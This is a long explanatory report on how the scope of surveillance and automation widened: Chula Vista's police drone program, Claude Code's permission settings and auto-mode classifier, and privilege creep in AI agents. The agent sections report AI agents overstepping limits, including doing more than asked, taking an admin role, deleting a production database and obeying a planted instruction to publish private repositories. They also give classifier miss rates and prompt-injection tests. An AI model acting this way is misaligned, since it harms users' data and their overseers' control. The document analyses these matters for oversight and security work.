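An officer in a control room at police headquarters listens to live 911 calls. If a call seems to need a drone, the officer launches one from a rooftop, often before a dispatcher has sent anyone. The pilot steers it remotely, watches the video and tells officers on the ground what to expect. UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program*, a reprint of a 2026 report in the San Diego Union-Tribune, describes a team of a lieutenant, a sergeant and two full-time pilots. The department also has a "drone-in-a-box" that can launch, navigate and return on its own.

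Pilots hear the calls through Live911, software the department adopted in April 2020, according to a Chula Vista Police Department release (2026). The software widened the range of calls that could lead to a flight. In October 2023 a sergeant heard callers report a burning car on the freeway, in calls that would normally have gone to the California Highway Patrol. A drone found the car, and officers pulled the driver out moments before flames engulfed it.

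The camera records whenever a drone is out on a call. The California Court of Appeal reasoned in *Arturo Castañares v. The Superior Court of San Diego County* (2023) that drones must sometimes end up filming private backyards on the way, including pool parties and sunbathing. Department policy forbids pilots from intentionally recording places where people reasonably expect privacy, except with a warrant or in an emergency. Police spokesman Manny Salazar said in 2026 that pilots may not point the camera downward until they are over the location of the call. That rule would prevent much of the filming of backyards, but residents cannot check whether pilots follow it without seeing the footage.

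### What counts as a call

The Chula Vista police prepared for the program with unusual care. They held public forums, consulted civil rights groups and adopted many of the ACLU's recommendations on drones, including publishing flight paths and restricting flights to calls for service. The department's *Drone Program* page still states that policy prohibits "general surveillance or general patrol operations".

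But a call for service can be about almost anything. The page gives crimes in progress, fires, traffic accidents and dangerous people as examples. In one week of July 2023, The Marshall Project (2023) found flights for robberies and assaults but also for public indecency and welfare checks. Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024) describes uses ranging from noise complaints to homicides, and in March 2021 the police sent a drone to look for debris on a road. These flights didn't break the promise, because someone had called, but they are hard to reconcile with Salazar's 2026 statement that "we only use them for high-priority calls", unless the department has since become more selective.

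The department's written list of purposes is wider than its public promise. The Chula Vista Police Department's *2023-2024 Annual Military Equipment Report* (2024) lists calls for service alongside fires, crime scene photography and "other public safety and life preservation missions", and states that the list is not exhaustive. The list is broad partly because it also covers small drones that officers carry to a scene.

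During the pandemic, the police also used drones to make announcements at homeless encampments. These flights could easily count as public safety missions under the written list. But addressing people on the ground is a different purpose from checking on an emergency, and residents who had heard only about 911 calls probably would not have expected it.

### The rule that kept drones close

Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules normally require drone pilots to keep the drone in sight, because they can't look out of a cockpit window to help avoid collisions. To fly farther, a police department needs a waiver, which exempts it from this rule if it meets safety conditions. Chula Vista's police department obtained a series of FAA approvals, which it listed in its 2026 release.

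| Date | What the FAA allowed | Effect in Chula Vista |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Flights beyond the pilot's line of sight | The radius grew from one mile to three. |
| August 2019 | A second launch site | Drones covered about a third of the city, where nearly 70% of priority calls came from. |
| November 2020 | Two drones close together at one incident | Police could watch a scene continuously. |
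| March 2021 | Launches from anywhere in the city | With more launch sites, coverage became citywide by November. |
| February 2025 | Flights in previously restricted airspace | Drones began operating at an amphitheater used for concerts. |

Tripling the radius gave the circle around headquarters nine times the area, although the drones had to stay within the city limits. The ban on patrols did not need to change because it limited the reasons for a flight, not the distance.

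These were formal expansions, since the police had requested them from the FAA, which has authority over the airspace. But the FAA was deciding whether drones would hit other aircraft or fall on people. Its *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization (CoW/A)* (2025) describes a typical first-responder drone as flying somewhere "in order to do something (undefined)". An aviation regulator can reasonably leave the purpose undefined, but the line-of-sight rule therefore protected privacy only by accident, much as incompatible software had delayed Europe's DNA network.

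The waivers increased the area under surveillance more than the number of flights. In March 2021, before coverage was citywide, drones responded to about 370 calls. Figures in the department's annual reports work out to about 380 first-responder flights a month in 2023 and about 250 in 2024. By then, the number of pilots and their shifts may have limited flights more than flight restrictions did, though the reports don't explain the fall. One report dates the start of some night flying to March 2023, and the next dates it to March 2024.

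Other departments now get similar permission much faster. In 2023 the FAA introduced a standard waiver application that cut approval time from more than six months to a few days, according to DroneXL (2023). At the end of 2024, after a five-week wait, police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, received permission to fly a drone without a person watching it from a rooftop, Government Technology reported. Police1 described another waiver, introduced in November 2024, that allowed flights of up to a mile beyond the line of sight and was not restricted to emergencies.

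By July 2025, the FAA's expedited waiver set no fixed maximum distance, allowed flights at night and lasted four years. It required police to report incidents but not to file regular reports. About 1,500 police and sheriff's departments were flying drones by late 2024, two and a half times as many as in 2018, according to Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025). Many of these departments probably don't send drones to 911 calls, but the waivers make it easier to start.

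A permanent rule may soon make drone flights beyond the pilot's line of sight routine. The FAA proposed the rule in August 2025 and had until December 7, 2026, to issue the final version, which was still under federal review on December 3 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The proposal would also require some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones.

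### One flight in ten without an explanation

In 2024 the magazine WIRED tested the department's promise against the police's own flight data. Since April 2021 the police have published each flight's path online, usually with a brief reason. WIRED analysed more than 22 million coordinates from these flights and compared the flights with 911 call records. About one in ten flights had no stated purpose and matched no relevant call. The police listed the reason for 498 flights as "unknown problem".

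At least some of the gaps have an innocent explanation. The department warns that its flight databases depend partly on manual data entry and may differ from the actual flights. The appeal judges also noted that the police had written reports for every drone flight in March 2021, so officers may have recorded a reason that never reached the website. "Unknown problem" may accurately describe a call in which someone hung up or couldn't say what was wrong, but the label would fit almost any use, as "investigation" does in a license plate search.

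WIRED's findings show that the public cannot use the website to rule out secret drone patrols, though they do not show that any took place. If the rate WIRED found held for all 20,000 missions flown by July 2024, about 2,000 would have no public explanation. Residents also had some reason to want more than an assurance, because the department had unwittingly given immigration agencies access to its license plate data for three years from 2017, according to inewsource, a nonprofit newsroom in San Diego.

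Even a well-documented flight passes over people who have nothing to do with the call. The average route crossed 13 census blocks and could expose about 4,700 residents to the camera, according to DroneXL's (2024) summary of WIRED's analysis. Drones flew more often over the poorer, largely immigrant west side than over the wealthier east. The police attribute this to higher crime in the west, which is consistent with its large share of priority calls. That explanation justifies the drones' destinations, but it doesn't reduce the exposure of residents who live under busy routes.

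### Seconds saved and officers not sent

The department's favourite example is a 2019 call about a man waving what looked like a gun. A drone arrived within about 90 seconds, and the pilot saw the man light a cigarette with the object before officers reached him. The pilot in what appears to be the same case told the ABA Journal's *Do police drones foster trust or threaten civil rights and privacy?* that he had at first thought the object was more likely a gun. The video may well have prevented a shooting, but only because the pilot kept watching after his first guess.

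By May 8, 2026, the department had counted 17,170 missions on which the drone arrived first, about two-thirds of the total. Drones had played a role in 4,138 arrests. On 4,629 missions, nearly one in five, the police decided that patrol officers did not need to go. In nearby Oceanside, which began a similar program in August 2025, the police decided this on almost a third of missions.

The average response time of 97 seconds includes only flights on which the drone beat the patrol car, so it leaves out the drone's slower arrivals. It also doesn't show how much sooner anyone got help. The number of calls resolved without officers is a better measure of saved work, although some of those calls might not have received a visit anyway. Saving work matters in Chula Vista because the department has the fewest officers per resident in the region, according to its acting chief.

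They also help explain why drones go to minor calls. A robbery still requires an officer, but a drone alone can confirm that the debris has gone from the road. A short-staffed department can therefore save the most officer visits on routine calls, and it will be tempted to send drones to more of them.

### Four years for 25 videos

In April 2021 Arturo Castañares, the publisher of La Prensa San Diego, asked for all drone footage from the previous month, except for videos from ongoing investigations. He wanted to check that the police were not spying on residents. The city refused, claiming that every video was an investigative record and therefore exempt from California's public records law. It argued that officers treat any 911 call as a possible crime until they know otherwise. For example, a brush fire might be arson, and a person on the ground might have been shot.

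A trial judge agreed in April 2023, but the Court of Appeal overturned the decision that December. It noted that police might send a drone to look for a mountain lion, a water leak or a stranded driver without suspecting a crime. The city had to sort the videos into three groups: those in an investigation file, those from other inquiries into possible crimes, and those from purely factual inquiries. The first two groups were exempt from disclosure. The city could still argue for withholding the third on other grounds, such as privacy or the cost of redaction.

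Those grounds had some merit. The city estimated that blurring and reviewing nearly 92 hours of video would take 229 working days, and said it wanted to avoid losing the program to "excessive costs and risks to the public's privacy" (Times of San Diego, 2024). But if the footage was too intrusive to release without months of blurring, residents had good reason to worry about the police collecting it.

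The city eventually listed 356 videos, 298 of them with a case number, according to La Prensa San Diego's *LPSD Publisher Wins Lawsuit Over Police Drone Videos* (2025). The city put only seven in the third group and tried to withhold those too. The trial judge watched 37 disputed videos and in May 2025 ordered the city to release 25, about 7% of the month's total. The City of Chula Vista (2025) said that part of the ruling conflicted with privacy law and asked the state Supreme Court to intervene, but the court declined in August.

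La Prensa San Diego's *CV Ordered to Pay $500K to LPSD Lawyers in Drone Case* describes two of the released videos. One shows a drone looking for a burning car, and the other shows a search of a freeway for a crashed Jeep. Neither search found the vehicle. Both flights followed calls, as the police had promised. The city had to pay $499,114 for the newspaper's lawyers, on top of about $400,000 it had spent on its own lawyers by December 2023. The videos might have supported the city's case if it had released them in 2021.

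The lawsuit gave the public a way to check what the flights were for, but it did not limit them. In a brief supporting the city, the Los Angeles County Police Chiefs' Association wrote that drone data could be combined with license plate readers and "enhanced" by facial recognition, which suggests how the purpose of the flights might widen next. There is no evidence that Chula Vista has done this.

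### An annual count of equipment

California's Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481), in force since January 2022, classes drones as military equipment, along with armored vehicles and tear gas. According to the City of Chula Vista's *Assembly Bill (AB) 481* page, police need the city council to approve a written policy before they fund, acquire or use such equipment. Each year they must report how they used it, what it cost, how much they have and what they plan to buy. The report must also include complaints, the results of any internal audits and violations of the policy. The council then votes on whether the department has complied.

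Chula Vista's reports recorded no drone complaints or policy violations in 2023 or 2024. They group flights into broad types, such as first-responder, tactical and SWAT missions, so the council cannot tell from them how many flights were for shootings and how many were for noise complaints. WIRED published its analysis in mid-2024, but the police department's *Annual Report of CVPD’s Military Equipment Use* for that year, a slide presentation, does not mention the unexplained flights.

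The equipment count is more precise but can mislead about growth. The department reported 36 drones for 2024 and 46 in its latest report, but only about 17 of the 46 are in use. The rest are old models that it has not yet sold or discarded. First-responder flights fell by about a third between 2023 and 2024. The inventory also does not include the radius that mattered so much in 2019.

The reports have helped journalists compare agencies across the county, but there is no sign that they have changed how Chula Vista uses its drones. The council unanimously approved the latest report in April 2026. When presenting the 2024 figures, the department had asked the council to allow future changes to the military equipment policy by resolution, which is generally quicker than passing an ordinance. That would make it easier to formally widen the permitted uses, though the council would still have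 to vote.

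## Claude Code: how users and the developer widened a coding agent's permissions

Claude Code is an AI agent that Anthropic sells to programmers. A user describes a task in a terminal or a code editor, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands on the user's computer until it finishes or needs help. At first it asked permission before nearly every step that could change something. Users loosened those limits one setting at a time. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default so that a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews most of the risky steps.

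No council, court or regulator took part in widening Claude Code's permissions. Almost all the usage figures come from Anthropic, which can measure what its users do but has a commercial interest in the results.

### An agent that asks first

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the original default as "purposefully conservative". Claude Code could read the project's files without approval, but the user had to approve every change to a file and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system, which can do anything from listing a folder to erasing it). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, recorded the same arrangement.

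A permission prompt shows the command and a short description, such as `npm test` and "Run the test suite". According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the user can answer yes, no, or yes and "don't ask again" for similar commands. For a file edit, "don't ask again" lasts until the session ends. For a shell command, Claude Code saves the answer as a rule for that project, so the permission still applies after the task ends.

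These prompts kept the agent's decision weight low, because nothing changed on the computer until a person agreed. But a developer may have to answer dozens or hundreds of them a day, and Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. People who see that many prompts tend to stop reading them, which security researchers call approval fatigue.

### What experienced users changed

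Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which drew on millions of interactions, reported that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Auto mode did not exist yet, so in most sessions without manual approval, probably nothing reviewed the agent's actions before they ran.

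Anthropic attributes the increase to gradually growing trust, but the data can't establish that. The analysis covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than others to switch off the prompts from the start. Anthropic also notes that everyone began with the prompts on, so some users may have taken a while to find the setting they wanted.

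Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops.) Anthropic concluded that these users had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* described the difference in the same figures as small, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

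Anthropic used its model Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing a dangerous action is not among the five common reasons in the study, although some of the corrections may have done that. Users seem to have interrupted mostly to get the work right. Interruption is also a poor defence against an action like deleting a folder, which finishes before the user can stop it.

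The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks it came partly from users trusting the agent with more ambitious work, and not only from better models. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing fast and many were back from the holidays. The measure depends heavily on who is using the product and for what, so it is only weak evidence about permissions.

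### Allow-rules

An allow-rule is a saved pattern, and Claude Code runs any matching command without asking. A user tired of approving tests can allow commands that begin with `npm test`, while other commands still need approval.

A rule for a programming language permits far more. `Bash(python:*)` covers every command that begins with "python", which starts a program that carries out whatever instructions a script contains. A script might tidy a spreadsheet, erase a disk or upload private files, and the rule permits all of these because it matches only the command, not the script's contents. The agent has often written the script itself, so the user has in effect approved in advance almost anything the agent might write.

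Approving a script once has the same weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for permission. In 31, the permission prompt showed a command whose effects the user could not reasonably have worked out. Because the sample includes only reports of damage, it doesn't show how often auto-approval leads to damage.

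Many Claude Code users had written very broad rules. Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow-rule by hand, a share that was growing by about one percentage point a week. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote rules had one with practically no limit. If they are shares of the rule-writers, about a quarter of all active users had such a rule.

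Other users turned the permission prompts off instead of using rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started in "bypass permissions" mode, which runs almost everything without a check and is switched on with the command-line option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends this mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where a mistake can't reach anything important. Anthropic does not say how many of these sessions ran in isolation, so the share that went against its advice is unknown.

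Whether these expansions were formal depends on who owned the computer. A freelance programmer is entitled to decide what an agent may do on her own laptop, but an employee may not have that right on a work computer. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, hated the prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous, for security and legal reasons, to let them skip permissions altogether. An engineer who did so anyway would have widened the agent's scope informally, with one command-line option and probably without anyone else noticing.

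People can easily lose track of broad rules, even without a security policy. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface". After someone chooses "always allow", the prompts that might have reminded them of that choice no longer appear.

### Does a 97% approval rate mean that nobody is looking?

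By August 2026 users were approving 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% Anthropic reported in March. They approved only 61% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are inattentive, because most commands that a coding agent runs are harmless and an alert person would approve those too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its own coding agent, which can't get bored, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. The comparison with plans is also suggestive but not conclusive. A plan describes in ordinary language how the agent would do a job, and users may reject one because they prefer another approach.

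Users' own reports provide better evidence. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, most of whom used Claude Code, in August and September 2026. It found that 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet or connected tools.

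Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and there was no sign that they used more safeguards to compensate. People who knew of security incidents involving agents were less careful than people who didn't, even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents.

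The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, and the researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast. The exact percentages may therefore not apply to programmers in general, though respondents are unlikely to have exaggerated their own carelessness.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show what the agent has changed in a file, were less likely than others to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, unlike a cryptic line of shell code.

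*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that deadlines matter as well as fatigue. Participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review to keep work moving. The study therefore warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust. Several participants had also seen an agent do more than they asked without leaving the folder they had given it access to. Folder and command permissions do little to prevent this, because each step can be permitted even when the work as a whole goes beyond the request.

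### How auto mode decides

Auto mode passes the approvals to a second AI model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, explains what happens when the agent wants to act:

1. If the action only reads files or matches a narrow allow-rule, it runs immediately.
2. If the action edits a file inside the project, it also runs immediately, because programmers can normally undo edits with version control.
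3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A fast first pass answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower second pass reasons about it and makes the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could otherwise persuade it to allow a bad action. More than twenty rules describe what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, turning off logging, and sending internal data to outsiders. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the permission prompts return.

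In one case at Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, and the classifier detected the mismatch.

Auto mode widens what the agent may do alone for users who had approved everything by hand. Edits inside the project used to wait for their approval and now happen without prior review. For users with a broad allow-rule such as `Bash(python:*)`, auto mode narrows what the agent may do alone. Claude Code sets aside such rules while auto mode is on, because otherwise the commands that can do the most damage would bypass the classifier.

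The old rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode. A developer who switches back to manual approval for a delicate job may therefore find that Python commands run without review because of a rule from months earlier.

### How auto mode became the default

Auto mode went from an experiment to the normal setting in about five months.

| Date in 2026 | Status of auto mode |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Research preview for customers on Team plans, who had to switch it on |
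| 10 July | Available to all Claude Code users who chose it |
| 14 August | Default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 25 September | Default on all Claude Code plans |
| Late October | Due to become the default in most other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans |

The September date comes from *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026), a user's guide on a Taiwanese programming site. Anthropic's documentation confirms the change but gives only a version number.

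This was a formal expansion, because Anthropic has the authority to set its own product's defaults. It also followed what users were already doing, much as the Danish parliament changed the law on DNA registration after most police districts had already followed the new practice for years. Anthropic announced the change a week ahead. Users could easily refuse it, since one keyboard shortcut returns a session to manual approval, and administrators can disable auto mode for a whole organisation.

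Vonk (2026), who had been using auto mode by choice since June, wrote in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that "a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it". Anthropic automatically moved users who had never picked a mode and had until then been approving actions by hand. Users who had chosen a different default might see a one-time offer to switch, and pinned defaults did not change. The new default was therefore most certain to reach people who still had permission prompts on, while some users who had turned off every check could continue as before.

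### Codex, OpenAI's coding agent

By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, an isolated space where it can edit the project and run commands without asking, and it asks the user before reaching outside. Trębacz and colleagues found that users at OpenAI had loosened these limits too. A "sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with "python", and one settings file let Codex start another copy of itself with all the checks off. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a separate agent judges requests to leave the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720, and only three ended with a question to the user. In May, OpenAI's documentation named the user as the default reviewer. According to the Chinese news service 新浪财经 (2026), OpenAI made Auto-review free in October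 for everyone signed in with a ChatGPT account, but users still had to turn it on in the settings.

### People and the classifier on the same dangerous commands

Anthropic's main evidence for the new default is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The research vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

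The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. Both allowed the same 110 commands.

People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Fatigue may explain much of that decline, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked faster from the start. But fatigue can't be the main reason people did so badly, because even early in a session they approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

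This may be partly because the testers had little to lose. They were not working on their own projects, and they might reasonably have assumed that nothing in a paid study could do real harm. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably look more carefully, so 13.6% is probably too low for real work, though it is unclear by how much.

The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have made them easier for the classifier to catch. An agent's mistakes are often harder to spot, because a command can be reasonable in itself but not what the user wanted. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 actions of this kind from its own employees' sessions, in which the agent had gone too far while trying to help. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4%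 of ordinary actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The engineering post called the 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permissions. It said auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves each action by hand.

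### Harm in flagged sessions

The experiment can't show what happens in real work, so Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyse their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity ran from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a company's live database.

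Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at severity level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often Claude Code causes serious harm overall. They could also mislead about the difference between the modes. If Anthropic's systems flagged many harmless auto mode sessions, the share with serious harm would fall even if the mode were no safer. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

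Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode was not yet the default. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each step by hand when working on production infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents because the work is riskier. But auto mode sessions probably run longer and give the agent more chances to do damage, which makes their lower figure more impressive. Anthropic could settle much of this by assigning the mode at random for a few weeks and publishing the results.

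Anthropic also brought in outside testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried synthetic attacks on the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack the newest Claude models with hidden instructions. No attempt succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with all permission checks off, so the low success rate was due more to the models than to auto mode.

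### Lost oversight or a better check

The whole change can be described as a loss of oversight. A person used to approve every command. About half the command-line users wrote rules to avoid approval requests, and then Anthropic removed the requests from the default. Anthropic benefits when its agent works longer without stopping. By Anthropic's count, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The company had also advised policymakers in February not to require human approval of every action.

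The alternative is that the prompts had already failed as a check, and Anthropic replaced them with something that works better. For the typical user, the evidence favours this view. The experiment's figures may not carry over to real work, but people could block four times as many dangerous commands as they did in the study and still do worse than the classifier. The survey by Wu and colleagues, who have no stake in auto mode, also suggests that close review of each action was already uncommon. Users who move from bypass mode to auto mode gain a check where they had almost none.

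Careful reviewers are worse off if they accept the default without noticing. There may be few of them, but they are probably more common where the work is sensitive. Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to production systems themselves, but under the new default they have to remember to do so.

Without prompts, all users also lose a chance to notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, a loss the experiment didn't measure. Prompts showed what the agent was about to do, and some users must have caught misunderstandings this way, even if they only glanced at them. Wu and colleagues found that such misunderstandings are the most common reason developers step in. A classifier designed to detect danger won't stop an agent from spending an hour on harmless but pointless work, which does less harm than deleting a database but happens far more often.

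A lower rate of harm per session also doesn't guarantee less harm in total. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, the proposed changes that programmers submit for review. If people give the agent more work and let it run overnight, it will take many more actions and could cause more accidents, even if a smaller share of those actions are bad. Nobody has published the figures that would show whether this has happened.

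Anthropic compared its classifier only with the existing prompts. It could instead have kept the human check and improved the prompts, for example by asking less often and showing what a command would change. Asking less often might not help much, since people already did badly early in the experiment. Showing a command's effects looks more promising, because the developers who inspected diffs were more careful. A sandbox doesn't rely on anyone's attention, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's finding that sandboxing cuts the number of prompts by 84%. But someone has to set up the sandbox for each new tool, and it interferes with work that needs the network. Sandboxing is optional in Claude Code and on by default in Codex.

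The case for auto mode is weakest outside programming. When Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps, it noted that the data in its August article covered only Claude Code. In its February study, Anthropic had called software unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. They can't do that with an email the agent has already sent. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company whose 550 employees have auto mode by default, the platform engineering team's manager set his own auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages.

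## AI agents that keep permissions after the task is over

Suppose an AI agent has to send a client an invoice. It needs to read a timesheet, write to the accounts, and then send an email. If it gains access at each step and nothing takes that access away, it can still do all three the next morning, when someone asks it to tidy a calendar. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this privilege creep, meaning that a permission stays usable after the last step that justified it.

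Each permission may have been sensible when it was granted, but the agent's scope still widens because permissions stay in the settings after they are no longer needed, as happens with old allow-rules in Claude Code. Privilege creep is an unusual kind of informal expansion because it may happen without anyone doing anything new.

A leftover permission does no harm while it is unused, but it can increase the damage if the agent makes a mistake or follows an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email.

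### One token for every repository

Agents often have too much access even before their scope widens. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers keep their code in repositories. The assistant logs in with an access token, which works like a password. One common type, the "classic" token with repository access, lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the token's owner can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools in that repository.

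Anyone who can manipulate the agent can use the rest of its access. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite an attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository reportedly led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

GitHub also offers tokens that can only read one chosen repository, and such a token would have prevented the attack. But the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code, and the one after that may involve another repository. Someone who has to create a new token for each task will be tempted to create one that covers everything. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same temptation among developers, who give agents a broad set of tools and credentials at the start because agents are valuable for their flexibility.

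People may also not know how much access a token gives. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that was doing a routine job in a test environment for the company PocketOS. The agent used a token meant for managing internet domains that could also delete live data. In about nine seconds, it erased the company's production database and the backups stored with it.

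### Measuring leftover access

Yu and colleagues propose three measures. Capability-Step Exposure (CSE) adds up, over all steps, the number of permissions that the agent could use at each step but does not need for it. It equals Σₜ |Aₜ ∖ Pₜ|, where Aₜ is the set of permissions usable at step t and Pₜ is the set that the step requires. Stale-after-use exposure counts only the permissions that an earlier step needed but the current and later steps do not, so it measures privilege creep directly. Residual Privilege Debt (RPD) is the number of permissions still usable when the work is over.

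The invoice task has three steps, and each needs one permission. Suppose the company's system also has two permissions that the task never needs, one for deleting client records and one for changing bank details. The table applies the four granting rules that Yu and colleagues compare.

| Granting rule | Usable permissions at steps 1, 2, 3 | CSE | Stale-after-use exposure | RPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
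| Full access: everything, all the time | 5, 5, 5 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 5 |
| Task scope: the three that the task needs, from the start | 3, 3, 3 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 |
| On demand: each one when first needed, with no withdrawal | 1, 2, 3 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 |
| Step lease: each one for its own step only | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rules produce the same stale-after-use exposure because, under each of them, the agent can still read timesheets at step 2 and can still read timesheets and write invoices at step 3. Task scope removes permissions the task never needs, and granting on demand also prevents the agent from holding permissions before it needs them. Only the step lease removes permissions once the agent no longer needs them.

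The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when necessary, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). This helps limit early exposure, but it does not prevent privilege creep unless something later revokes the permissions.

### What the replay of 12 workflows can show

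Yu and colleagues tested the four rules on 12 workflows they had written, four each for file storage, communication and cloud operations. A program replayed the same fixed requests under every rule, once normally and once with an attack that tried to use a leftover permission. In the normal runs, average CSE was 117.3 under full access, 26 under task scope, 13 on demand and zero with step leases. Average stale-after-use exposure was 13 under each of the first three rules. The attack could always reach its target under those three rules and never could with step leases.

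These figures follow from the definitions, so they are not experimental findings. Each step needed one permission, and no workflow needed the same permission twice. A workflow of n steps therefore has a CSE of n(n − 1) under task scope and half that under on-demand scope. For workflows of four, five, six and seven steps, the task-scope values are 12, 20, 30 and 42, which average 26. The replay confirms that the software counts correctly and that the measures separate different kinds of excess.

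Yu and colleagues describe their replay as showing "possibility and measurement, not prevalence". It cannot show how agents behave, because no AI model took part. A real agent retries, changes its plan and goes back for details it missed. If it has to reread the timesheet before sending the invoice, it still needs permission to do so, and a step lease would have to grant that permission again. The researchers had also written down in advance which permission each step needed, which gave the step lease an advantage that no working system has.

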